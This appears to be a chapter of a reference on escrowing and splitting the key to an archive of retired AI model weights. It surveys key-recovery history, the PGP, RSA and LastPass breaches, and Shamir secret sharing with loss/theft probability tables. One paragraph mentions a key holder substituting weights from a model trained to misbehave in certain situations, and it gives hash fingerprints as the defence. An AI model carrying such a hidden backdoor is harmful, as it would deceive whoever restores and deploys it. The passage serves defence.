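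The committee also discussed how many escrow agents there should be. A few large ones would be a "big, fat target", but on a fixed budget each could afford better protection than if there were many small ones. The committee suggested that a well-funded agent might be more secure than the key's owner, in which case escrow would add only a negligible risk.

The arithmetic is correct, but how much risk escrow adds depends heavily on how well the owner guards its copy compared with the agent. If thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the owner's copy over the life of the archive and, independently, a 1% chance of stealing the agent's, the chance that they get at least one is 10.9%, so escrow adds little risk. If the figures are reversed, escrow raises the risk from 1% to 10.9%. An AI company that spends heavily on guarding its weights is probably closer to the second case, especially if its agent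 is an ordinary law firm.

The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) returned to government access. The committee accepted that such access "necessarily weakens" security to some degree, by an amount that depends on the technical and operational details. It heard three proposals for keeping the risk small, but reviewing them was outside its task, and it found the added risk hard to quantify. Neither report shows that anyone has built a secure recovery system of the kind governments want.

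The two sides disagree little about an owner's own archive. Some early critics of the cryptographers objected that companies were already developing recovery products. Abelson and colleagues replied in 1998 that many of these products served narrow purposes, for which the extra risk might be appropriate or would at least be easier to measure.

The dispute over government access remains unsettled, and police have stronger grounds for complaint than they did at the time of Clipper. According to the National Academies, investigators encountered encryption in 125 of 3,168 American wiretaps in 2016 and could not decipher the messages in 101 of those 125. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after press reports that the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access.

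### Which objections apply to an archive of weights

Most of the objections that arise from the government's special demands do not apply to a company that chooses to escrow the key to its retired models, expects to open the archive rarely, and can wait weeks when it does. Most of the objections to trusting other people with a valuable secret still apply.

| Objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
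| Access is secret from the owner | Does not hold | The owner sets up the escrow and can require agents to report every request |
| The system is too large to secure | Does not hold | There is one owner, perhaps a few dozen models and a handful of holders |
| Agents must respond within hours | Does not hold | Holders can spend weeks checking a request |
| Escrow destroys forward secrecy | Does not hold | An archive needs a lasting key with or without escrow |
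| Escrow adds a route to the data | Holds in part | Each outside copy is a new route, but the owner chose it and can inspect it |
| Complex systems contain hidden flaws | Holds in part | The system is small, but people use it so rarely that a flaw could go unnoticed for years |
| Keys have too wide a scope | Holds in part | The owner can divide the models among several keys, but then has more keys to look after |
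| Key holders can forge data | Holds in part | A holder could substitute altered weights, though a published fingerprint would reveal it |
| Several governments have a claim | Holds in part | The owner can choose the countries, but each holder must obey its own courts |
| Insiders can abuse their position | Holds | The owner cannot vet or watch an agent's staff as closely as its own |
| Concentrated keys attract thieves | Holds | One archive key may open every model the company has retired |
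| Requests may be false | Holds | Release may depend on events that are hard to verify, such as the end of the company |
| Agents go bankrupt or change owners | Holds | The key must outlast many of the institutions that might hold it |

Forward secrecy doesn't apply to an archive, which exists so that someone can decrypt old data, but a company can still borrow the idea of limiting what one stolen key exposes. If the company encrypts everything it retires between 2025 and 2045 under one archive key, a thief who gets that key in 2045 can open 20 years of models. If it creates a new archive key every five years and stores the old ones separately, the same theft would expose five years of models.

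An owner that gives an outsider a complete copy of its key may also be exposed to secret access. The National Research Council observed that a company acting as its own escrow agent will know when its keys have been revealed. The owner can require an outside agent by contract to report requests for the key, but a court may be able to order the agent to hand it over and keep quiet. The owner can avoid this risk by giving no single outsider enough to open the archive.

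Contracts are also a weak defence against dishonest insiders. In 1996, the National Research Council discussed legal liability for careless or corrupt escrow agents, and draft government rules would have required agents to carry insurance. Such measures encourage agents to be careful, but the owner can sue only if it discovers the theft, and a payout would not bring the weights back. A more useful idea in the draft rules was that one person's failure should never be enough to expose a key. An archive can require this without any law, for example by copying Clipper's rule that no officer could open a safe alone.

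False requests worry me less while the company still exists, because the escrow agent can phone several people there to check. After the company ends, the agent may hear from an insolvency administrator, a firm that bought the company's assets, a group of former employees and a foundation that claims to be the successor, all with credible paperwork. An ordinary office is protected by staff who know the people making requests, but that will be little help if everybody who set up the escrow has retired.

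An archive can use a long delay as protection, which the police could never have accepted. The agent can announce the request publicly and wait three months for objections before it releases anything. This would hinder a forger who relies on haste and secrecy. The announcement would also alert thieves that a key is about to move, so the agent would have to keep the time and place of the handover secret.

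The longer an escrow agent must hold a key, the more likely it is to fail or change hands. Abelson and colleagues were thinking of a few years, but an archive may need its agents for 50. A law firm holding the key, for example, might merge with one that represents a rival AI company. The owner could ask for the key back but could not be certain that nobody had kept a copy, so it would be prudent to re-encrypt the data keys under a new archive key and have every holder of the old ciphertext destroy it.

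Forgery may be the easiest of the remaining problems to overlook. Someone who holds the archive key and can also reach the storage could replace a model with an altered version, perhaps one trained to misbehave in certain situations, and it would decrypt normally. The company can guard against this by computing a cryptographic hash of each encrypted file when it creates the archive. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, that changes completely if anyone alters the file. It doesn't help a thief decrypt anything, so the company can publish it widely, and anyone who restores the model in 2060 can use it to check that the file is the original.

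The company could instead sign each file digitally, but it should not then escrow the signing key along with the archive key. Anderson and Roe (1997) explained why in *The GCHQ Protocol and Its Problems*, a critique of a British government email system in which officials would have issued users' keys. They wrote that copies of a suspect's bank statements may be evidence against him, but not if the police can forge his cheques without leaving a trace. Losing a signing key does little harm in any case, because the signatures it has already made remain valid and the company can make a new key for the next model.

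## How do companies keep recovery keys, and how have those keys been stolen?

Companies have kept spare keys to their own data since at least the 1990s, because employees forget passwords, change jobs, fall ill and sometimes die, and the company still needs their files. The cryptographers who criticised government key recovery in 1998 were willing to accept this kind. These corporate systems are the closest practical experience an archive owner can learn from, because many organizations have run them and thieves have had decades to attack them.

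### PGP's additional decryption key

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is a program Philip Zimmermann wrote for encrypting email and files. Each user has a key pair, a public key that encrypts messages to them and a private key that decrypts those messages. As with Clipper, each message gets a new session key, which PGP encrypts with the recipient's public key.

In 1997, Zimmermann's company added a feature called the additional decryption key. If Carol writes to Billy, whose employer uses the feature, it works like this:

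1. The employer creates its own key pair and keeps the private half.
2. Billy adds a note to his public key that names the employer's key, and signs the note digitally to show that he agrees.
3. Carol's copy of PGP finds the note and warns her that a second key is attached.
4. If she accepts, PGP encrypts the session key twice, once for Billy and once for his employer, and sends both copies with the message.
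5. Either Billy's private key or his employer's can now decrypt the message.

In *ADK bug in PGP*, Zimmermann (2000) compared the signed note to a yellow Post-it on the public key. Corporate customers wanted to read a file if an employee was on vacation, had died in a plane crash or had forgotten a passphrase. He wrote that the company could not have sold PGP without the feature. He considered key escrow an especially bad idea and thought PGP's feature was gentler because it required the consent of both the sender and the recipient.

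Billy's consent may not mean much, because an employee can hardly refuse to sign the note if his boss insists on it. But the employer can't use its own key to sign anything in Billy's name, as it could with a copy of his private key.

PGP's feature appeared while an industry group, the Key Recovery Alliance, was promoting key recovery in commercial products. Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems* says the group had 30 member companies and disbanded in 1999. According to Zimmermann, its members mostly wanted export licences, and PGP's feature was unrelated to the group.

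### Microsoft's archived keys

Many companies run a certification authority, a server that issues digital certificates linking a public key to a person or computer. Microsoft's version can also archive employees' private keys. An administrator first appoints one or more key recovery agents, who each have a key pair for the purpose. When an employee's computer requests a certificate, Microsoft describes roughly these steps:

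1. The computer checks that it has reached the right server, encrypts the employee's private key so that only that server can read it, and sends it with the request.
2. The server decrypts the private key and checks that it matches the employee's public key.
3. The server encrypts the private key again, this time so that any one of the recovery agents can decrypt it.
4. The server stores the result in its database and wipes the unencrypted key from its memory.

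If the employee loses the key, a certificate manager finds the encrypted copy in the database and passes it to a recovery agent. The agent decrypts it and puts it in a password-protected file for the employee. Microsoft recommends giving the two jobs to different people so that neither can recover a key alone. By default, the server archives only encryption keys, since losing a signing key does little harm.

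The server encrypts each archived key only for the recovery agents the company has at the time. If a company appoints Ann as its recovery agent in 2026, adds Ben in 2030, and Ann loses her private key in 2031, the company can no longer recover any key it archived before 2030, even though Ben is still an agent. Microsoft explained this in a blog post because many administrators wrongly expected the server to re-encrypt old keys when they added an agent. The remedy is to export every archived key and import it again, which Microsoft admits is a bit cumbersome.

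The post also points out that a recovery agent's key needs its own backup. If the only copy is in the agent's user profile on one computer, losing that profile may leave the company unable to recover anything. An AI company could make both mistakes if it encrypted each retired model's data key for whichever escrow agents it had that year.

The certificates that let someone act as a recovery agent also need protection. In Windows Server 2003, only an enterprise or domain administrator could request one by default, according to Microsoft's *Implementing Key Archival Walkthrough*. Those administrator accounts are the most powerful on a company's network, so an intruder who captures one can do a great deal of other damage.

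### BitLocker's recovery passwords

BitLocker encrypts a Windows computer's entire drive and is enabled by default on many machines, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026). A security chip normally unlocks the drive at startup, but Windows asks for a recovery password if someone has replaced the motherboard, changed the startup software or entered the wrong PIN too many times.

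A BitLocker recovery password has 48 digits, in eight blocks of six. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery process* explains that each block has a built-in check for typing mistakes, because users often mishear the digits over the phone. Each block is a multiple of 11. For example, one of Microsoft's sample passwords begins with 496298, which is 11 × 45,118. If a user gets one digit wrong, or swaps two different digits that are next to each other, the block is no longer a multiple of 11, so the computer can tell which block is wrong. Each block has 65,536 possible values, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible passwords, far too many to guess. A similar check would help on an archive key printed for a bank vault, since a stranger may have to type it in 30 years later.

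The backup location for a BitLocker recovery password depends on who manages the computer. An employer can have its computers save their recovery passwords in the company directory, a database of users and devices. For a personal computer, Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* recommends storing the password in the owner's Microsoft account, and Microsoft's *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key* says it is typically stored there. Users can also print it or save it to a file.

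In Microsoft's cloud directory, users can look up the recovery passwords for their own computers by default, and so can some administrators, including help desk staff with the right role. In the older kind of directory that a company runs on its own servers, only domain administrators can read them unless they delegate the task. According to Microsoft's *Manage BitLocker recovery keys and user self-service options*, the company's device management service records who looked at each key and when.

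Microsoft advises the help desk to check that the caller is the computer's authorised user, and to find out why the drive locked, before reading out the password. A company can set its computers to create a new recovery password each time one is used. But the older directory keeps all of a computer's previous passwords until someone deletes the computer's entry, and an old password could still open a copy of the drive that a thief made before the change.

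Companies that use BitLocker can avoid tracking a password for every drive by giving a data recovery agent a certificate that works as a master key. They can also prevent BitLocker from encrypting a drive until the directory has saved the drive's recovery password. An AI company could adopt a stricter rule and keep its last unencrypted copy of a model until someone has used the escrowed key to decrypt the archived copy.

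A court can also order Microsoft to hand over keys stored with it. HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* reports that the company gave up the keys to three laptops under a warrant in a fraud investigation in Guam, and that it receives about 20 such requests a year.

The three systems protect against different accidents, and a thief needs different things to abuse them:

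| System | What it protects against | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| PGP's additional decryption key | An absent employee or a forgotten passphrase | The company's private key and the encrypted messages |
| Microsoft's key archival | An employee's lost private key | One recovery agent's private key, the key database and the employee's encrypted files |
| BitLocker recovery passwords | A forgotten PIN or a change of hardware | The recovery password and the drive |

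In every case, the thief needs the ciphertext as well as the key. This protects a laptop in someone's bag, but not an archive whose owner has to assume that outsiders already have a copy.

### The recovery keys that nobody had approved

Ralf Senderek's *Key-Experiments* (August 2000) showed that PGP would use additional decryption keys that the owner had never agreed to. Senderek examined PGP's key files byte by byte and found that the signature a user places on his own key protects only part of the data stored with it, so anyone can change the rest without invalidating the signature. PGP put the note naming an employer's key in the protected part, but it also accepted one placed in the unprotected part.

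He created a key for an imaginary user called Billy Clean, with no additional decryption key, and another key called "control". He then inserted a note naming "control" in the unprotected part of Billy's key and tried the altered key in five programs:

| Program | Result with the altered key |
|---|---|
| PGP 2.6.3 | Could not load the key, because its format was too new |
| PGP 5.0 | Displayed a warning but encrypted the message only for Billy |
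| PGP 5.5.3 | Encrypted the message for Billy and for "control" |
| PGP 6.5.1 | Encrypted the message for Billy and for "control" |
| GnuPG 1.0.1, a free alternative | Ignored the note and encrypted the message only for Billy |

Senderek could then read Billy's message with the "control" key. Careful users read each other a key's fingerprint over the phone, but that would not have exposed the trick. PGP calculates the fingerprint only from the key itself, so adding the note didn't change it.

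Ross Anderson, who co-wrote the 1998 report on key recovery, publicised the discovery on a mailing list. *Serious bug in PGP* (Anderson, 2000) includes an explanation from his student Steve Early, who had found the mistake in PGP's source code. The function that searched for the note could report whether the note was in the protected part, but the programmers had never used that information.

An attacker would have needed a lot of luck to exploit this. CERT/CC (2000), a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, listed the conditions. The sender had to use a vulnerable version of PGP and the altered copy of the recipient's key, and click through a warning. The attacker's own key had to be in the sender's collection already, signed by an authority the sender trusted, and the attacker had to intercept the message. CERT/CC thought an insider known to the victim might manage this,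 but a stranger probably wouldn't.

Zimmermann called it an especially embarrassing bug but denied that it was a back door. His team released a corrected version within about 18 hours. It also searched the public key servers, where people publish their keys, and found no unauthorised notes, although the bug had existed for nearly three years. This is good evidence against widespread abuse, but the search could not have found an altered key emailed privately to a single victim.

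Anderson wrote that the bug "spectacularly confirms" the 1998 report's prediction that escrow would make secure systems harder to build. The comparison with GnuPG supports him, since GnuPG had no recovery feature and was safe, while PGP exposed even users who had never wanted one. But CERT/CC said the flaw was not inherent in additional decryption keys, and the fix was simple. The bug is evidence that recovery features add places for mistakes, but weaker evidence that nobody can build them safely.

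A similar flaw could affect an archive of model weights. A company that escrows its data keys may keep a list of the escrow agents' public keys and encrypt every new data key for each agent. Someone who added his own public key to that list would receive a working copy of the data key for every model the company retired afterwards. The agents would not notice, because their own copies would still work. The archivist should therefore check a signature on the whole list each time she uses it, and confirm that the archive contains exactly as many encrypted copies of the data key as there are agents.

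### RSA's copies of its customers' secrets

RSA Security, which had been a member of the Key Recovery Alliance, also sold SecurID tokens, small devices that employees used to log in to their companies' networks. A token displayed a new code about every minute, calculated from the time and a secret number called a seed. The customer's server calculated the same code from its own copy of the seed to check that the employee had the token. Anyone else with the seed could also calculate the codes.

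RSA made the tokens and kept copies of their seeds, apparently so that it could send customers their seeds again if they lost them. Each customer needed only its own seeds, but RSA's store covered the tokens of thousands of organizations, including banks, government agencies and weapons manufacturers. The 1998 report had warned about this kind of concentrated target.

In March 2011, intruders emailed small groups of RSA employees a spreadsheet supposedly about recruitment plans. One employee opened it, and it exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash software to take control of the computer. From there, the intruders reached more valuable systems. On 17 March, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, told customers in an open letter that the thieves had taken information about SecurID. He said the information would not enable a successful direct attack on customers but could weaken their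 protection as part of a broader attack.

RSA did not say publicly at the time whether the stolen information included seeds. Ten years later, former employees confirmed to *Wired* that it did. Even with a seed, an attacker would normally also need to know whose token it belonged to and that person's PIN, so Coviello's assessment was defensible. But customers could not judge their own risk without knowing what had been stolen.

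On 21 May, the American defence company Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network. The company said it had stopped the attack quickly and that no customer, programme or employee data had been compromised. In June, RSA confirmed that the attackers had used information stolen from RSA as part of the attack. RSA then offered to replace customers' tokens, and its parent company, EMC, set aside $66 million to deal with the consequences.

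The stolen seeds were useful to the attackers only while customers kept using the old tokens, so paying for replacements could repair much of the damage. Replacing a stolen archive key does not give the same protection, because the thief may already have the old ciphertext.

RSA's customers also depended on a copy of their seeds that they did not control, so a theft from RSA could expose them however well they guarded their own copies. An AI company should ask whether the maker of its hardware security modules or escrow software keeps anything that would help someone reconstruct the key.

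### One of four engineers at LastPass

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores a customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. The company copied its customer database, including the vaults, to Amazon's cloud storage in case of disaster. In 2022, someone stole that backup. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the theft in unusual detail.

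LastPass had taken care to separate the secrets that protected the backup. A thief needed three:

| Secret | Purpose | Where the thief got it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup key, in encrypted form | To decrypt the backup | LastPass's source code |
| Decryption key | To unlock the backup key | A senior engineer's work vault |
| Amazon access key | To download the backup | The same engineer's work vault |

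In August 2022, an intruder got into the work laptop of a LastPass software developer in Europe and copied 14 of the company's roughly 200 source code repositories. One contained the encrypted backup key. LastPass believed this key was still safe, because the key needed to decrypt it was stored only in the work vaults of four senior engineers.

On 12 August, the day after LastPass received its first alert about the developer's account, someone attacked the home computer of one of the four engineers. The attacker exploited a known flaw in the engineer's old version of Plex, a media streaming program, to install software that recorded what the engineer typed, including the master password to the work vault. LastPass also required a second proof of identity, but the attacker got around that with a file copied from the engineer's computer that marked the computer as a trusted device. The engineer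 had linked a personal vault to the work vault, so the same master password opened both.

LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the intruder could still get into the engineer's vault and exported its contents on 20 August. LastPass said in a statement quoted by Security Affairs that the exported notes included keys to other cloud storage and to some critical database backups. The intruder used stolen keys to copy the customer backup between 19 August and 22 September.

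Amazon's monitoring raised another alert on 15 October, after the thief tried something unusual. The alert went to a mailing list that included only one LastPass employee. The others on the list worked for a sister company, and there was confusion about who should deal with the alert. LastPass's security team did not hear about it for 18 days.

The thief obtained the email addresses of about 1.6 million people in Britain and the encrypted vaults of about 1.2 million. The ICO (2025) announced a fine of £1.2 million in December 2025, mainly because LastPass had let senior staff open their work vaults on their own devices and link them to their personal vaults. LastPass had banned its employees from linking vaults in May 2023 and finished giving them all company mobile devices at the end of 2024.

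The vaults were harder to open because LastPass never had its customers' master passwords. The ICO found no evidence that the thief had decrypted any vaults. But according to TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass*, researchers have linked a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. These findings could both be right, because a thief can try to guess master passwords on his own computers, unseen by LastPass or a regulator.

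How long that takes depends on the customer's password. By default, LastPass put each master password through 100,100 rounds of a slow calculation to slow down guessing. If the thief's machine can do ten billion rounds a second, it can make about 100,000 guesses a second. It could then try a billion common passwords in less than three hours, but trying every password of 12 random characters would take about 150 billion years. The same applies to an escrowed archive key protected by a passphrase, because a thief may be able to guess a passphrase that a lawyer has to remember, even though the key itself is impossible to guess.

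The theft also shows how separation can fail. LastPass had divided access among three secrets, but one engineer's vault held two of them. Any of the four engineers with the decryption key would have been a good target, so the intruder only had to find the one with the weakest home computer.

### Why the cases give no rate of theft

The thefts at RSA and LastPass show that capable attackers look for stores of keys and sometimes reach them. Both thieves started by compromising an employee's computer, and neither had to break a cipher. But these cases don't show how likely an AI company's escrowed key is to be stolen.

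To calculate a rate, someone would have to know how many comparable stores there are, and how many thefts nobody reports or even notices. Companies have no reason to announce that their recovery keys are still safe. The following figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on these unknowns. They assume that the public has heard of two thefts in 15 years, and give the chance that thieves would rob a similar store at least once in 50 years:

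| Number of comparable stores | If every theft becomes public | If one theft in five becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3% | 15% |
| 20 | 28% | 82% |

The same two thefts are compatible with a store that is fairly safe and one that will probably be robbed.

The publicly known cases are also a biased sample. The ICO could investigate LastPass because the backup contained personal data, and RSA had to warn customers who relied on its tokens. A law firm that discovered that a copy of one client's key was missing might tell only that client. Lost keys are probably reported even less often, since a company that can no longer decrypt its old files has nothing to gain by announcing it.

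RSA and LastPass, which were not escrow agents for an archive, kept their secrets on systems that employees used in their daily work and that an intruder could reach over a network. An intruder could not use a recruitment spreadsheet or an old version of Plex to reach an archive key kept on paper in a bank vault, although a burglar or a dishonest employee could still take it. These cases are strong evidence against keeping an escrowed key on an engineer's computer, but they provide very little evidence about how often people steal from vaults.

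## How does splitting a key among several holders change the odds of loss and theft?

Splitting a key can reduce the risks of both loss and theft, which extra full copies cannot do. Nobody knows how often escrow agents fail, so an owner can only compare arrangements under assumed failure rates.

Clipper's exclusive-or split always needed both halves. A more flexible method had existed since 1979.

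### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a threshold scheme that splits a secret into n shares, any k of which can recover it, for any choice of k and n.

*How to Share a Secret* begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. Each group of five must be shut out by a lock that the other six can all open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's scheme gives each scientist one number.

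One way to split a key uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and k points fix a curve whose formula has powers of x up to k − 1. The owner hides the key as the height at which a random curve of this kind crosses the vertical axis, and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve.

Here is a 3-of-5 split of the secret 11. As in the telephone example, the calculation keeps only remainders, this time after division by 17. The owner picks two random numbers between 0 and 16, say 4 and 3, and uses them to write the formula 11 + 4x + 3x². Holder 1 gets its value at x = 1, holder 2 its value at x = 2, and so on:

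| Holder | 11 + 4x + 3x² | Share (remainder after division by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 31 | 14 |
| 3 | 50 | 16 |
| 4 | 75 | 7 |
| 5 | 106 | 4 |

The owner then destroys the formula. Suppose that holders 1, 2 and 3 later meet to recover the secret. They know that the formula was s + ax + bx², but not what s, a and b were. Their shares give them three equations:

- s + a + b = 1
- s + 2a + 4b = 14
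- s + 3a + 9b = 16

If they multiply the first equation by 3, subtract 3 times the second and add the third, a and b cancel out, leaving s = 3 − 42 + 16 = −23. Adding 17 twice gives 11. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. For example, holders 3, 4 and 5 use 10, −15 and 6, which gives 160 − 105 + 24 = 79, and the remainder after dividing by 17 is again 11.

### Why two shares reveal nothing

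Now suppose that a thief has robbed holders 1 and 2, and so has the shares 1 and 14. He can try every possible secret from 0 to 16 and ask which random numbers would have produced those two shares. For each secret, there is exactly one pair that fits. Four of the 17 cases are:

| Possible secret | a | b | Holder 3's share in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 11 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
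| 16 | 5 | 14 | 4 |

The owner chose a and b at random, so every pair is equally likely, and so is every secret. The thief has a 1 in 17 chance of guessing correctly, the same as before he stole any shares. The same argument works for any k, because k − 1 shares always leave exactly one curve for each possible secret.

A thief who steals two shares of a key split 3-of-5 cannot recover the key, even with a faster computer, because the two shares don't contain enough information. This is useful for an archive meant to last for decades. Someone may eventually find a weakness in today's ciphers, but no discovery could make two shares enough to recover the key.

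This holds only if the owner does the arithmetic with remainders and allows 0 as a random number. With ordinary whole numbers, holder 1 would have received 18 and could have concluded that the secret was at most 18. If the owner had excluded 0 as a value for b, the thief in the example could have ruled out 5 as the secret, because only 5 requires b to be 0.

A real archive key has 32 bytes, so software either replaces 17 with a very large prime number or splits the key one byte at a time. With both methods, each share is about as long as the key and fits on a sheet of paper. The basic scheme has no protection against mistakes. If holder 3 misread 16 as 15, the three holders would get 10 instead of 11 and would not notice the error until the archive failed to decrypt.

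With k = 3 and n = 5, the owner could still rebuild the key after a fire destroyed two shares and thieves copied two of the remaining three, and the thieves would learn nothing about the key. Shamir described the general case as one in which misfortune destroys half the pieces and security breaches expose all but one of the rest. The threshold also gives the holders power over the archive, since any three can open it together and any three can block access by refusing to take part.

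### The odds when holders fail independently

Let p be the chance that a holder loses a share over the life of the archive, and q the chance that a thief obtains it. The owner loses the key if more than n − k holders lose their shares. A thief can rebuild it if he gets at least k shares. If the holders' accidents are independent, the chances are:

- Loss: the sum, for i from n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ
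- Exposure: the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n.

For illustration, give every holder a 10% chance of loss and a 5% chance of exposure. These rates are invented, and the arithmetic is this reference's own. A 3-of-5 split fails through loss if three, four or five holders lose their shares. There are ten possible groups of three, and the chance for each is 0.1³ × 0.9², so together they contribute 0.81%. Groups of four add 0.045%, and the case in which everyone loses a share adds 0.001%, for a total of 0.86%. The same method gives the other figures:

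| Arrangement | Chance that the owner loses the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 10% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-3 | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |

A 3-of-3 split is harder to steal than three full copies but easier to lose, because a thief must rob all three holders, while the key is lost if any one holder loses their share. Both 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 splits are less prone to both loss and theft than a single key.

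Splitting improves the odds only when the holders are fairly reliable. If each had a 50% chance of losing a share, a 2-of-3 split would also have a 50% chance of losing the key, and with less reliable holders it would be more likely to lose the key than a single holder would. Holders could easily become that unreliable over a long period. A holder with a 2% chance of losing a share each year has a 64% chance of losing it within 50 years. A 3-of-5 split among such holders would lose the key 74% of the time, unless somebody replaced missing shares.

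### Choosing the threshold

An owner with five holders also has to choose the threshold k. A higher threshold makes theft harder and loss easier, so the best choice depends on how bad each outcome is. If losing the key does 1 unit of harm and exposing it does r units, the expected harm of an arrangement is its chance of loss plus r times its chance of exposure.

For 3-of-5, that is 0.00856 + 0.00116r. For 4-of-5, it is 0.08146 + 0.00003r. The second is smaller only when r is more than about 65. In other words, an owner who considers theft 20 times as bad as loss should still choose 3-of-5. The full range looks like this:

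| Threshold | Chance of loss | Chance of exposure | Best if exposure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.001% | 22.6% | less than 0.002 times as bad as loss |
| 2-of-5 | 0.05% | 2.3% | 0.002 to 0.4 times as bad |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.12% | 0.4 to 65 times as bad |
| 4-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.003% | 65 to 11,000 times as bad |
| 5-of-5 | 41% | 0.00003% | more than 11,000 times as bad |

The middle threshold is the best choice over a wide range, which helps an owner who cannot put a precise figure on either harm, but the boundaries of that range move a good deal if the assumptions change. If each holder had a 2% chance of loss instead of 10%, 4-of-5 would be better than 3-of-5 once exposure was about 3.3 times as bad as loss. An owner who picks dependable holders can therefore use a higher threshold. Arithmetic can't establish whether theft of a retired model is worse than its loss, or by how much.

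### Eyal's search through every combination

The calculations so far treat loss and exposure as separate accidents, but a burglar who takes the only copy of a share causes both. Eyal (2021) accounts for this in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, which examines how many keys someone should use to protect digital money. His problem resembles an archive owner's because cryptocurrency owners have no bank to turn to if they lose their keys or a thief uses them.

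In Eyal's model, each key is in one of four states:

| State | Can the owner use it? | Can an attacker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | No |
| Lost | No | No |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | No | Yes |

In archive terms, a leaked key is exposed, while a stolen key is both exposed and lost. A "wallet" in the model is a rule that determines which combinations of keys are sufficient. The rule might accept any two of three keys, or keys 1 and 2 together, or key 3 alone. The wallet fails if the owner does not have an acceptable combination or if an attacker does.

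Eyal gave each state a probability, listed every combination of states, and added up the probabilities of those in which the rule worked. Three keys can be in 64 combinations of states. There are 18 sensible rules for three keys, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. He checked every rule for up to five keys. For more keys, he used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a set of rules, changes them at random and keeps the ones that fail least often. The algorithm came close to the true optimum in the cases where he could check it.

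With two keys, the best policy is sometimes to ignore one of them. This happens when the difference between the chance of loss and the chance of a leak is smaller than the chance of theft. Suppose that each key has a 2% chance of being lost, a 2% chance of leaking and a 1% chance of being stolen. Eyal's formulas then give these results:

- One key fails 5% of the time.
- Two keys fail 5.95% of the time if either one is enough.
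- Two keys also fail 5.95% of the time if both are necessary.

If either of two keys can unlock the weights, the second key protects against loss but gives thieves another target. If both keys are needed, the second key protects against leaks but gives the owner another key to lose. Theft of one key defeats both rules, because the thief can unlock the weights under the first and the owner, now missing a key, can't unlock them under the second. Such a theft is twice as likely with two keys as with one.

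With a third key and the same rates, a 2-of-3 rule fails 0.5% of the time, about a tenth as often as a single key. Eyal found that 2-of-3 was the best of the 18 rules in many realistic settings, particularly when losses and leaks were about equally likely. When loss was the much greater danger, it was better to let any one key suffice, and when leaks were the much greater danger, it was better to require all three.

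He also found that an even number of keys can be a waste. If theft is the only danger and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, a 2-of-3 rule fails about 0.03% of the time. Adding a fourth key does not help, because two thefts give the attacker enough keys under a 2-of-4 rule and leave the owner with too few under a 3-of-4 rule. A fifth key allows a 3-of-5 rule, which survives two thefts and fails about 0.001% of the time.

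The best rule for four keys often gave one key more weight than the others. When theft was possible and losses and leaks were both rare and about equally likely, the best rule accepted either key 4 with any one other key, or the other three keys together. An archive owner could implement this rule with an ordinary 3-of-5 split by giving two shares to one holder.

Having more keys often mattered more than having more reliable ones. With a 1% chance of theft per key, seven keys that each had a 3% chance of loss were about ten times safer than three keys that each had a 1% chance of loss. On these figures, an owner might do better with seven ordinary law firms than with three excellent vaults. But Eyal pointed out that recruiting more key holders may mean relying on less trustworthy people, which raises the fault rates.

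He counted lost keys and theft as equally bad, because the money is gone either way. But an archive owner may think one is much worse than the other, and should then adjust the threshold as described above.

The model also needs to know how often keys fail, but Eyal's paper described studies of this as "critically missing". In his summary for the site techdecsec, he told readers they would have to estimate the probabilities themselves. He put a calculator online for trying different rules with up to four keys, but warned against using it for real money. He also assumed, for simplicity, that faults in different keys are independent, though he acknowledged that two keys kept in one place can disappear together and that two employees can conspire.

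### When several holders fail at once

A single event that defeats several safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure, can greatly reduce the protection that splitting a key provides. The key to the 3-of-5 archive has a 0.12% chance of exposure. If there is also a 1% chance of one event that exposes every share, such as a virus on the computer that split the key, the chance of exposure rises to 1% + 99% × 0.12%, or about 1.1%, which is about nine times as high.

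Adding more shares barely reduces that figure. A 4-of-7 split would cut the independent part of the risk from 0.12% to 0.02%, but the total would fall only from 1.1% to 1.0%. Raising the threshold would also barely help, since a thief who has all five shares can meet any threshold. Halving the chance of the shared event would help far more, bringing the total down to about 0.6%.

Smaller overlaps also raise both risks. If the owner of a 3-of-5 split puts two of the shares in the same safe, and the two are always lost or stolen together, the odds become exactly those of a 2-of-3 split. The chance of loss rises from 0.86% to 2.8%, and the chance of exposure from 0.12% to 0.7%.

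Electronic elections are a good place to look for such failures. Many voting systems divide the decryption key among several trustees so that no single official can read anyone's ballot. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira conclude in *REACTIVE* that, in practice, the trustees rarely provide much protection. They often have little idea what their role is, and they typically all run the same software from a single supplier, so if that software leaked the keys, it would leak all of them.

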